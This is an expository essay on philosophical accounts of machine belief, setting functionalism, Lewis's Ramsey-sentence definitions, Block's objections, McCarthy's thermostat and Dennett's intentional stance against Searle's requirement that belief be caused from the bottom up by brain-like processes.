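# Causal accounts of belief in machines, and Searle's demand that belief be caused from the bottom up

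## Belief, aboutness and two directions of causation

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes an inner state a belief. Functionalists hold that its causes and effects do. They say a state is the belief that it is raining if things like the sight of rain cause it and if, together with other states like a wish to stay dry, it causes actions like fetching an umbrella. On this view, what the system is made of does not matter, so a machine could have beliefs. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) replied that no pattern of causes and effects from input to output is enough. He held that a belief exists only where small-scale processes produce it, and that these processes must have the same power to produce beliefs as processes in the brain.

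The two sides disagreed early on about whether a household thermostat can have beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He granted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he offered it "partly as a provocation", but he thought it legitimate because talk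 of belief can give the same information about a machine as about a person.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's sentence and held that any theory implying it is false, because the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument. He also worried that if the thermostat has beliefs, then so do the telephone and the light switch, and nobody can say what distinguishes minds from livers. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that all machinery believes and reserved the word "belief" for systems that people can best describe by ascribing beliefs to them.

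Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked on language and social institutions as well as the mind. Kuhn (2025) reports in *John Searle (1932-2025)* that Searle died on 17 September 2025. The 1980 article is his most famous work because it contains the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. The journal printed the article alongside 27 commentaries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and replies have appeared ever since.

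### What a belief is

To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief therefore has two parts, an attitude and a content, which is what the believer takes to be true. The University of Western Ontario's course notes, *Searle Ch. 2 The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, explain that Searle writes this as S(p), where S is the attitude, which he calls the psychological mode, and p is the content. The belief that it is raining is written Bel(it is raining). A hope or a fear that it is raining has the same content but a different attitude. Not every mental state has a whole proposition as its content, since a person can simply hate Harry.

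The content of a belief is distinct from the words that express it. Someone who speaks only French and someone who speaks only English can both believe that it is raining, and Searle emphasizes that one belief can be expressed in any number of ways in different languages. McCarthy also distinguished beliefs from words, though for another purpose. When he ascribed the belief "the room is too cold" to the thermostat, he took the sentence from our language and did not suppose that the device contains it or understands the concept of "too cold". People also keep beliefs they are not currently thinking about, as when a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that she has a sister.

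Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Suppose the sky is clear, but a gardener believes it is raining and her neighbour wants it to rain. The gardener is mistaken, and she can correct the mistake by giving up her belief. Her neighbour has made no mistake, and only rain would make the weather match the desire. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit because they have to match the world, whereas desires have a world-to-mind direction because the world would have to change to match them. A few states have neither direction. For example, someone who is sorry that it is raining takes the rain for granted and regrets it.

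A mental state's conditions of satisfaction are whatever must be so for it to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, a desire if the thing desired comes about, and an intention if the person carries it out. Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) holds that a state's content determines its conditions of satisfaction, while the attitude determines the direction of fit. The gardener's belief and the neighbour's desire therefore have the same condition, which is that it rains. If it does not rain, the fault is in the belief but not in the desire.

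In these terms, McCarthy's description of the thermostat includes a state that ought to match the room ("too cold") and a goal that the furnace brings the room to match. It also allows for error, since a child who holds a candle under the thermostat will, in McCarthy's words, "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", and the heat will go off in a cold house. Searle could accept every physical detail of this story, but he denies that anything in the device is literally true or false. He argues that because people build tools for their own purposes, they find it natural to describe the tools metaphorically, in words that apply literally only to people.

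The property at stake is intentionality, or aboutness, which a mental state has when it is directed at some object or state of affairs. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending to do something. Beliefs, fears and memories have it, as do intentions. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made it the mark of the mental, claiming that every mental phenomenon has an object and that no physical phenomenon has anything like one. Searle's claim is narrower, because he holds that pains, and anxieties that are not about anything, are mental states without intentionality.

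Aboutness is an odd relation because a thought can be about dinosaurs, which the thinker could never have met, or Harry Potter, who does not exist. A printed weather report is also about the weather, but only because people write and read it that way. Searle requires more of a mind, saying that the difference between systems that have mental states and systems that do not must be intrinsic to them, because otherwise any observer could decide that people lack minds and hurricanes have them.

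### Programs, machines and behaviour

Arguments about whether a computer could have beliefs easily go wrong because "computer" may mean a program, the machine running it, or the source of some observed behaviour. A program is an abstract set of rules for changing symbols according to their shape and position, not their meaning. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for BBC radio, gives a typical rule: when the machine is in a certain state and has a certain symbol on its tape, it erases the symbol or prints another, then enters a new state. Because the rule is abstract, it has no effect unless something physical follows it.

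McCarthy's thermostat is simple enough to show the difference. Write T for the room temperature and S for the setting, both in degrees. The whole rule is then:

- if T is at least S + 1, turn the heat off;
- if T is at most S − 1, turn the heat on;
- otherwise leave the heat as it is.

A strip of two metals that bends as it warms can implement this rule, as can an electronic sensor wired to a chip, or a person with a thermometer, a switch and the three lines on a card. These are different physical systems running the same program. The program is also distinct from the behaviour, which is the furnace going on and off through the night. A controller that looked up each temperature in a stored table would have a different program but might switch the furnace at exactly the same moments, so nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching the furnace.

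The mathematician Alan Turing described a precursor of the person with the card in 1948. His "paper machine" for playing chess was a program in plain English for a human being to carry out by hand. The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper stand for moves. Searle's own examples of unusual hardware include a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills, and another, which he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

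Searle held that machines can think, though he is often reported as saying they cannot. On his view, human beings are machines that think, and an artefact could think too if its makers duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, perhaps with a quite different chemistry. He denied only that something could think solely because it runs the right program. Notes on his 1990 *Scientific American* article in the MIT Open Learning Library quote him on the difference between the question about the physical, causal properties of actual or possible systems and the question about abstract programs that almost any material could carry.

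Searle defined strong and weak AI against this background. Weak AI, which he accepted, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. Strong AI is the view that an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind", so that it literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this was not in the story. Supporters of strong AI said that the machine understood the story, while supporters of weak AI could call the program a useful simulation of how people follow stories.

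Searle's definition of "strong AI" sets no level of performance, although many people now use the term for a system with human-level abilities. He insisted in the Reith Lecture that his objection did not depend on the state of computer technology, and he imagined a program that answers as well as a native speaker of Chinese.

Strong AI is also narrower than functionalism, although Searle tends to attack them together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists identify a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. These relations hold among states of a real system in real surroundings. Some early functionalists equated mental states with the states listed in a computer program, but most later ones have characterised them differently. A functionalist can therefore deny that a program is sufficient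 by itself, and can require, for instance, that cameras or eyes connect the inner states with the weather.

### Left to right and bottom up

Both sides of the dispute appeal to causes, but to different ones. Searle illustrates the difference with a pot of boiling water. One explanation for the boiling is that somebody put the pot on the stove and lit the flame. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle calls this a "left-right" explanation because it explains a later event by an earlier one, as if along a timeline. Another explanation is that the water molecules are now moving so fast that the pressure of their movement equals the outside air pressure. This explanation is "bottom-up" because it accounts for a feature of the whole pot by the behaviour of its very small parts.

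Both answers are true of the same pot, and a full account of the boiling would include both. They differ in how cause and effect are related. The flame was lit before the water boiled, and this happened outside the water. The moving molecules are the water, and they are moving while it boils. Searle uses liquidity to make the same point. In a recorded talk on Amara, he says that liquidity is a condition of the whole system, not "an extra juice" that the molecules squirt out. He thinks that the brain's processes cause conscious states in just this way, and that those states are features of the brain.

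A man looks out of the window, sees rain and picks up an umbrella. Light from the street affects his eyes, and he comes to believe that it is raining. That belief, together with his wish to stay dry, causes him to pick up the umbrella. This is left-right causation, or input-output causation, which runs from a stimulus through inner states to behaviour. At the same time, many nerve cells are active in his brain, and on Searle's view their activity produces the belief from the bottom up, as the motion of molecules produces boiling.

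A functionalist can agree that the man needs his nerve cells, and Searle can agree that the man's belief sends him to the umbrella stand. They disagree about which kind of causation makes the state a belief. If it is the input-output kind, the nerve cells matter only because they happen to fill the role in human beings, and silicon that filled the same role would do as well. If it is the bottom-up kind, a machine could have a state with all the usual causes and effects of the belief that it is raining, and reach for the umbrella at the right moment, without believing anything.

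## Defining belief by its causes and effects

Functionalism replaced an earlier theory that defined mental states by behaviour alone. In the mid-twentieth century, logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about what that person would do in various circumstances. "Amelia is thirsty", for example, would mean roughly that Amelia will drink if somebody offers her water. A behaviourist could likewise treat the belief that it is raining as a tendency to take an umbrella when going out.

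However, people with the same belief do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes neither raincoat nor umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A behaviourist could add "unless he likes getting wet" to the definition, but liking is a mental state, so the definition would no longer refer only to behaviour. Desires raise the same difficulty. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Ned Block (2007) observes that a person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows that it is an ice-cream cone and not a tube of axle grease, and has no stronger wish, such as to lose weight. A belief's effects depend on desires and a desire's effects on beliefs, so neither can be defined first.

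Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, added an argument about perfect actors. He argued that we can imagine people who feel pain but have, by some law of nature, all the behavioural tendencies of people who do not, and people who feel no pain but behave exactly as if they did. A machine that looked up every response in a stored table would raise a similar doubt about belief.

Functionalists kept the link between mind and behaviour but changed the theory in two ways. First, they hold that a belief is a real inner state, caused by the rain, which then helps to move the arm. Ryle had understood mental states in the way he understood the brittleness of glass. He thought that to call glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, not to name something inside it that causes the breaking. Second, functionalists define each mental state partly by its relations to the others. As the philosopher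 David Armstrong put it, the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all". David Lewis showed how to do this without the apparent circle of explaining belief by desire and desire by belief.

### Lewis's method

Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) begins with a detective telling his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, but they come to understand them because each name stands for whoever did the things in the story. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, X must be Plum. The listeners deduce this from the story and the facts, rather than adopting it merely for convenience.

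The detective could have begun with the words "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and then told the same story. Logicians call a statement of this form a Ramsey sentence, after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis proposed that words like "belief" and "desire" work as "X" and "Y" do. For these words, the story is what everybody knows about how mental states arise and what they lead to.

A small example shows each step. It starts from three everyday generalisations:

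1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. Cold water on a person's skin tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause the person to take an umbrella when going out.

The wording avoids "seeing rain" because seeing is itself a mental state. "Take an umbrella" must likewise mean only that the person's body moves in a way that brings the umbrella along. Armstrong pointed out that if "behaviour" means something done on purpose, it presupposes a mind and the definition is circular.

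The next step is to join the three generalisations into one sentence and put a variable in place of each mental term, x for the belief and y for the desire:

T(x, y) is the condition that rain in front of open eyes tends to cause x, cold water on the skin tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

Putting "there exist states x and y such that" in front, which logicians write as ∃x ∃y, gives the Ramsey sentence:

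∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This sentence is true if some pair of states has these causes and effects. One more clause turns it into a definition of each mental term:

- A person believes that it is raining if and only if there exist states x and y such that T(x, y), and the person is in x.
- A person desires to stay dry if and only if there exist states x and y such that T(x, y), and the person is in y.

The definitions contain words for rain, eyes, water, skin, umbrellas and causation, but no mental words, so they are no longer circular. They also correctly imply that Gene has the belief even though he leaves his umbrella behind. As he looks out at the rain, he is in x, the state that would lead him to take an umbrella if he were also in y. He leaves it behind because he is not in y.

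Lewis's own version is slightly stricter. He defined the belief as the first member of the only pair of states that fits the theory. The word "belief" therefore names nothing if no pair fits, like "the moon of Venus", or if several pairs fit equally well, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two.

The generalisations about rain and cold water tie x and y to different things outside the person. Without them, T would include only the claim that x and y together cause umbrella-taking, and we couldn't tell which was the belief and which the desire. Block raises this problem for physics in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Protons and antiprotons have symmetrical roles in physical theory, so a definition of "proton" by this method would also fit antiprotons.

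Even with its inputs in place, the example is far too simple to define belief. An umbrella stand with a rain sensor, a damp sensor and a motorised arm could satisfy it. Block makes the same point about a three-line theory of pain, which would be true of a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a tape recording of "ouch". Lewis wanted a much larger theory, made up of all the common-knowledge platitudes about how people in a given combination of mental states tend to react to a given stimulus. People who believe that it is raining also tend to expect wet streets, call off picnics, and change their minds on finding that the water comes from a sprinkler. The umbrella stand has no state with these effects.

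The theory cannot list every belief separately, because there is no limit to what people can believe. Lewis answered that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. The generalisations can then cover any proposition. One might be that a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, tends to come to believe q. *What is functionalism?* (Block 1996), an encyclopedia entry, gives another reason for treating belief as a relation. The belief that John loves Mary is obviously connected to the belief that Mary loves John, and a theory that listed the two as unrelated would leave out that connection. Jerry Fodor argued that only a language of thought, a system of sentence-like structures in the brain, could explain why anyone able to have one of these beliefs can also have the other.

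This logic does not prove that whatever fills the role is a belief. For that, Lewis also relied on the claim that mental words get their meaning from the platitudes, which he called a working hypothesis he had not tested. His only evidence was that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible and that the platitudes seem true by definition, as they would if the hypothesis were correct. Block objects that replacing words with variables loses something. Someone can accept that pain is the cause of worry and that worry is the effect of pain without accepting that pain is merely the cause of something. Similarly, a critic can agree that the belief that it is raining combines with the desire to stay dry, and still deny that every state with the same pattern of causes and effects is a belief.

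Lewis could correctly answer that "X" in the detective's story means nothing beyond its role. But the detective had just made the name up, whereas people talked about beliefs long before anyone collected platitudes about them. Lewis admitted that nobody ever introduced mental words as terms of a theory. He called the idea that somebody did a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would mean if it were true. Searle's disagreement with the functionalists starts with whether filling the role of a belief is enough to make something a belief.

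### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam had reached a similar view by way of computing. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, which first appeared in 1967, proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described such states with a machine table, which gives an output and a next state for each combination of present state and input. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

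| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

A customer who puts in a nickel moves the machine from S1 to S2, and another nickel then produces a Coke. As a crude picture of the theory, Block compares S1 to wanting a dime and S2 to wanting a nickel, though he adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. Like the thermostat's rule, the table doesn't specify the hardware, so the two states could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. Lewis's method would turn this table into a definition too. A machine is in S2 if there are two states related to coins, Cokes and each other as in the table, and the machine is in the second.

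Putnam allowed an organism's changes of state to be probabilistic, so a given state and input make various next states more or less likely. He also thought a creature capable of pain would need something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body.

The main weakness of this version is that a machine table describes the total state of a system. The Coke machine is in only one state at a time, S1 or S2, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once. If someone could hold or lack each of just twenty beliefs independently, a table would need 1,048,576 (2²⁰) states to cover the combinations, and none of those states would be the belief that it is raining. Lewis's x and y can occur together in the same person, as they must for the person to take an umbrella. Most functionalists have therefore replaced Putnam's method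 with Lewis's.

### Role and realizer

A causal role is a set of causes and effects, and its realizer is whatever has them. The word "carburettor" is defined by a role, since it applies to anything that mixes fuel and air for an engine. In the umbrella example, T describes the roles, and the realizer of x in a human being is presumably some pattern of activity in nerve cells. Something quite different might fill the same role in other creatures, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability.

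Putnam argued against the theory that mental states are brain states. A defender of that theory, he said, has to find a single physical and chemical state that is present whenever any creature is in pain and absent whenever it is not. The brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain would all have to share this state. He granted that this was possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory was meant to cover every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in mammals than in octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one did.

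Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is the role or the realizer. Lewis took it to be the realizer, and argued as follows:

- The belief that it is raining is the state that occupies a certain causal role (by definition).
- A certain neural state occupies that role (a discovery for physiology).
- Therefore the belief that it is raining is that neural state.

He allowed that a different state might fill the role in another species, or even in another person. "The belief that it is raining" would then work like "the winning number", which refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Role functionalists instead say that the belief is the more abstract property of having some state that fills the role, so a human being and a machine with different insides could literally share it. On either view, a machine could believe that it is raining.

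The choice between role and realizer matters for mental causation. If activity in nerve cells is enough to move a woman's arm towards the umbrella, the more abstract role property seems to contribute nothing. This is awkward for a theory that defines beliefs by what they cause. Lewis avoids the problem because he identifies the belief with the nerve-cell activity. Some role functionalists reply that a cause is something on which an effect depends, and that the woman would have left the umbrella behind if she had not believed it was raining. Others compare role and realizer to red and scarlet. A thing is red by being scarlet, and its redness does not compete with its scarletness to produce an effect. These replies seem reasonable, since otherwise the same argument would imply that hearts and earthquakes have no effects.

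### Common sense or psychology

Lewis took his theory from common sense, while other functionalists, including Putnam and Fodor, looked to scientific psychology. Block named this approach psychofunctionalism. Its supporters treat the nature of belief as something to discover, as chemists discovered the nature of water, and do not try to capture what people mean by "belief".

Common sense is a limited source for these definitions. Some of its platitudes about the mind are false, and it has none about many mental states. Block's example is the taste of tannin in wine, which drinkers recognise at once although few people could name its typical causes and effects. He also imagines surgeons who remove brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. If an accident destroys the body while the brain is out, the brain may go on thinking much as before, although it can no longer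 move a limb. A definition in terms of limb movements would wrongly imply that the brain has no beliefs. Psychologists could avoid this mistake by counting nerve impulses as the inputs and outputs.

Defining belief by human psychology may exclude too much. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and argue with them in philosophy journals. Psychologists then find that the Martian mind works on different principles, perhaps using a large memory where ours relies on calculation, or many axioms and few rules of inference where ours uses the reverse. Concluding that Martians believe nothing would be what Block calls chauvinism, the mistake of denying minds to things that have them. He calls the opposite mistake, ascribing minds to things that have none, liberalism. One remedy would be a universal psychology that covered all thinking creatures, but developing it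 would require first deciding which creatures think.

Common sense seems the better starting point for questions about machines, despite its gaps. An engineer has no reason to copy the details of human memory, and a test that required them would rule out most artificial systems regardless of what their states do. Common sense can also come to include scientific findings, as it did with parts of Freud's theory.

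### If every link counts

Lewis defines a belief and a desire together, because x and y appear in the same sentence. Suppose that Ann takes an umbrella when she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, while Ben pulls up his hood. A theory that is true of Ann is then false of Ben, so they share neither the belief nor the desire. Any state that interacts with these two will differ as well. Block and Fodor noticed that a trivial difference is enough to cause this problem, which philosophers call holism. If one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", and the theory includes both words, the two people may have almost no mental states in common.

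Lewis replied that the theory need not fit perfectly. If the detective gets one detail wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 instead of 11:17, the story is strictly true of nobody, but we can still tell who Y is. So Lewis required a creature to satisfy only most of the platitudes. With three generalisations, this would mean any two of the three. Ann and Ben both satisfy the ones about rain and cold water, so both believe that it is raining.

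With so few generalisations, the rule is far too lax. Two states caused by rain and cold water would pass even if they never affected behaviour. The rule is more sensible when there are hundreds of generalisations, because a system that satisfies most of them must resemble a believer in many ways. Nobody has said exactly how many are enough or which matter most, and Lewis conceded that the idea of a near fit is hard to analyse. This vagueness may not be a serious defect. People argue about whether a two-year-old who says "Daddy is a doctor" really believes it, and a good definition of belief should probably leave such cases unclear.

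### Inputs and outputs

A functional definition of belief connects to the outside world only through its inputs and outputs, so which systems can have beliefs depends heavily on how we describe those inputs and outputs. If we describe them as nerve impulses, no machine can have a belief. Describing outputs as movements of arms and legs is little better, because it excludes intelligent creatures we can easily imagine, such as one shaped like a snake or one that communicates by magnetic fields.

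The opposite course is to require only that a system have inputs and outputs of some kind. Block objects that a rich sheikh could then take control of Bolivia's economy and arrange its credits and debits to match his own mental states in every formal respect. He could use any economic quantities he liked, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. On this view, Bolivia's economy would have the sheikh's beliefs, which Block thinks absurd.

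Block doubts that any description can avoid both errors. He argues that even human outputs are hard to specify, because a badly burned patient might communicate in Morse code through her brain's electrical activity, thinking exciting thoughts for dots and dull ones for dashes. If mental states can have endlessly many physical forms, and mental states can serve as outputs, then outputs can have endlessly many physical forms too. Block claims only that functionalists still have to supply a description that works, not that this argument refutes functionalism.

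The best reply is to describe inputs and outputs in terms of the system's surroundings rather than its organs. For example, the input is rain, however the system detects it, and the output is whatever keeps the system dry, whether it uses an arm, a wheel or a magnetic field. Philosophers call this a "long-arm" theory. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) defend a version of it and hold that merely crunching numbers, with no natural connection to the things our thoughts are about, is not a mental life. The burned patient meets the long-arm definition because she can use Morse code to tell a nurse to close the window when it rains, but the Bolivian economy does not, because nothing in it responds to rain as such.

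This reply has problems too. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. On a long-arm theory, people there do not share our beliefs about water, although they reason and act just as we do. Some functionalists accept this result. Others define inputs at the surface of the body and try to describe a narrower kind of content that we and our twins would share, but they have not agreed on what it is. The long-arm theorist also could no longer dismiss the sheikh's economy so easily if he linked it to rain gauges and a robot.

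### The population of China

Block's most famous example has the right inputs and outputs from the start. He first imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights show them what the sense organs are receiving, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one square of a machine table that describes you. For instance, one man waits until the card reads "G" and input light 17 comes on, then presses output button 191 and changes the card to "M".

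Then Block replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion at the time. The government gives each of them a two-way radio, and satellites display the state card where everyone can see it. For an hour this system controls the artificial body as your brain controls yours. Block says an hour is long enough, because a system's functional organisation depends on what it would do with other inputs as well as what it actually does. According to machine functionalism, the system has a mind like yours. Block thinks this very doubtful, especially if having a mind includes feeling pain or seeing red.

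Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by ruling that no creature that feels pain can have parts that could feel pain on their own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. Block replies with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons and imitate ordinary matter perfectly. We constantly exchange atoms with our surroundings, so if you lived among these people for some years, your body would gradually come to be made of their ships, but that would hardly stop you from thinking.

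A better reply is to question the intuition. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest that the system seems mindless only because it is too large for us to see as one thing. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might also conclude that there was no mind there. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the number of people, holding that an adequate machine table for a mind would need at least 10³⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. The figure is so large because the table needs a separate entry for each total state, and about a hundred million on-off switches have that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is hard to see why our intuitions about a billion people with radios should settle the matter. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson avoid the huge table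 by giving each citizen the job of one nerve cell, though they note that China would still have too few people.

The example is also much weaker against belief than against feeling, and Block largely accepts this. He points out that two people might function in the same way even though red things look to one as green things look to the other. It is much harder to imagine two people who function in the same way although one believes p and not q, while the other believes q and not p, since the difference would surely show in what they did in some possible situation. Block also concedes that if the crowd reproduced the processes that psychologists find in us, and not just a table of our reactions, we would have good reason to credit it with beliefs. Any true psychological theory about us would then be true of the crowd. He still doubts that it would feel anything. So unless belief requires consciousness,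 the population of China is at most a weak objection to functionalism about belief.

### What a system would need

A functionalist who wants to know whether an artificial system believes that p has to look for a state with the right causes and effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a short formula from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that covers the link with action. To believe that p is to have a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Lewis's method adds links to evidence and to other mental states. A system that meets most of the conditions may qualify even if it falls short on some. For a state B to be the belief that p, the main conditions are:

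- The fact that p, or evidence for it, tends to cause B through the system's inputs, and evidence against p tends to remove B.
- Other beliefs that support p tend to cause B, and B tends to cause further beliefs that follow from p.
- B combines with the system's desires to cause behaviour that would satisfy them if p were true, so that a change of desire leads to different behaviour while B stays the same.
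- The system also has states that fill the other roles in the theory, including desires.
- The same state B has all these causes and effects. It is not enough for one state to respond to the evidence while an unrelated state guides behaviour.
- B has regular connections with states whose contents are related, as the belief that John loves Mary has with the belief that Mary loves John.
- All these links would hold for inputs that the system never in fact receives, as well as for those it does.
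- On a long-arm theory, the inputs and outputs connect the system with the things that p is about.

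## Accounts that look only at behaviour and its prediction

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that belief requires less of a system's internal workings than Lewis's method does. On their accounts, whether a system believes that it is raining depends mainly on what it does, what it would do in other circumstances, and how well we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

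### McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but he treated the usefulness of doing so as a separate question. He thought ascribing beliefs was useful when it helped people understand, predict or repair a machine, and most useful when their knowledge of the machine's structure was very incomplete.

McCarthy also considered a program whose complete text we have. We could work out its behaviour step by step without mentioning belief, but he saw several reasons to mention it. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can also yield general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish. A programmer can often find a fault by asking which false belief would explain it, and then looking for the cause in the code. McCarthy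 acknowledged that all these reasons come from limits on what people can know and calculate. They explain why we would want to describe the program as having beliefs, but by themselves they give us no reason to think that it has them.

He took an example from his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in terms of belief and trying distinguished the possible faults correctly, but a plumber could have done so just as well by asking which sensor or valve had failed.

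McCarthy did not define belief by behaviour alone. I may think you are thick-headed, he pointed out, and be too polite to say so. He therefore assigned beliefs to a machine's internal states, writing B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B pairs each of three states with one of its three beliefs. Since people could invent many such pairings for any machine, he listed criteria for a good one:

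- The beliefs are as consistent as possible and include obvious consequences of one another.
- New beliefs come from observation, from messages or from earlier beliefs.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- Its assertions, if it makes any, are among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- The pairing uses no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state.

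Because of the last criterion, a stone that never changes or does anything has no beliefs. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats, so complexity is not the test. He compared a good pairing to the solution of a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. This comparison supports ascribing beliefs to systems with many connected states much more than it supports ascribing them to the thermostat, which has only three states.

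### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made this practice of prediction into a theory of belief. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's present condition. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

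1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a chess player carelessly leaves her queen where a computer can safely take it. She assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects to lose the queen. She can predict this without knowing anything about the computer's program or circuits. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it in this way predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is nothing more to being a believer.

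In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the worry that this makes belief a matter of the observer's convenience. He argued that some patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. A few words can completely describe a string of "01" repeated 500,000 times, whereas the shortest description of a random string of a million digits is usually about as long as the string. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The pattern may have exceptions, as long as the description plus a list of its errors is still shorter than the full list.

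He thought that beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour. In one of his examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to buy wine on the way. A human listener can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would need an enormous computation to make the same prediction, and would find the human's success miraculous. The Martian would have missed something real, that countless different movements of particles would have ended with the same dinner.

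McCarthy had made a similar point with robots in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. His robots know this rule and the starting position, so they know the entire physics of their world. But they can't use a general simulation to predict the future, because it would run slower than the world itself. McCarthy claimed, though he admitted he had no idea how to prove it, that a successful robot would have to predict the other robots by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them.

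Dennett's account is more objective than it first appears, because the observer doesn't decide whether a short description predicts well. But two people might ascribe different beliefs to the same system and predict its behaviour equally well, each with different errors. Dennett accepted that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

### If thermostats believe

Searle argued that artificial intelligence could not be a science of the mind if McCarthy was right that thermostats have beliefs. If they have beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, belief cannot distinguish minds from other things, because "now the mind is everywhere". Real beliefs, Searle wrote, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious, and he thought a "hunk of metal on the wall" plainly has no such beliefs.

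McCarthy's criteria exclude stones and probably cars, so "everywhere" is an exaggeration. He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat with three beliefs need not have hopes, memories or a mind in any fuller sense. Psychologists could grant the thermostat its three beliefs and still study what people have in addition, just as biologists count bacteria as living things and still study what is special about mammals.

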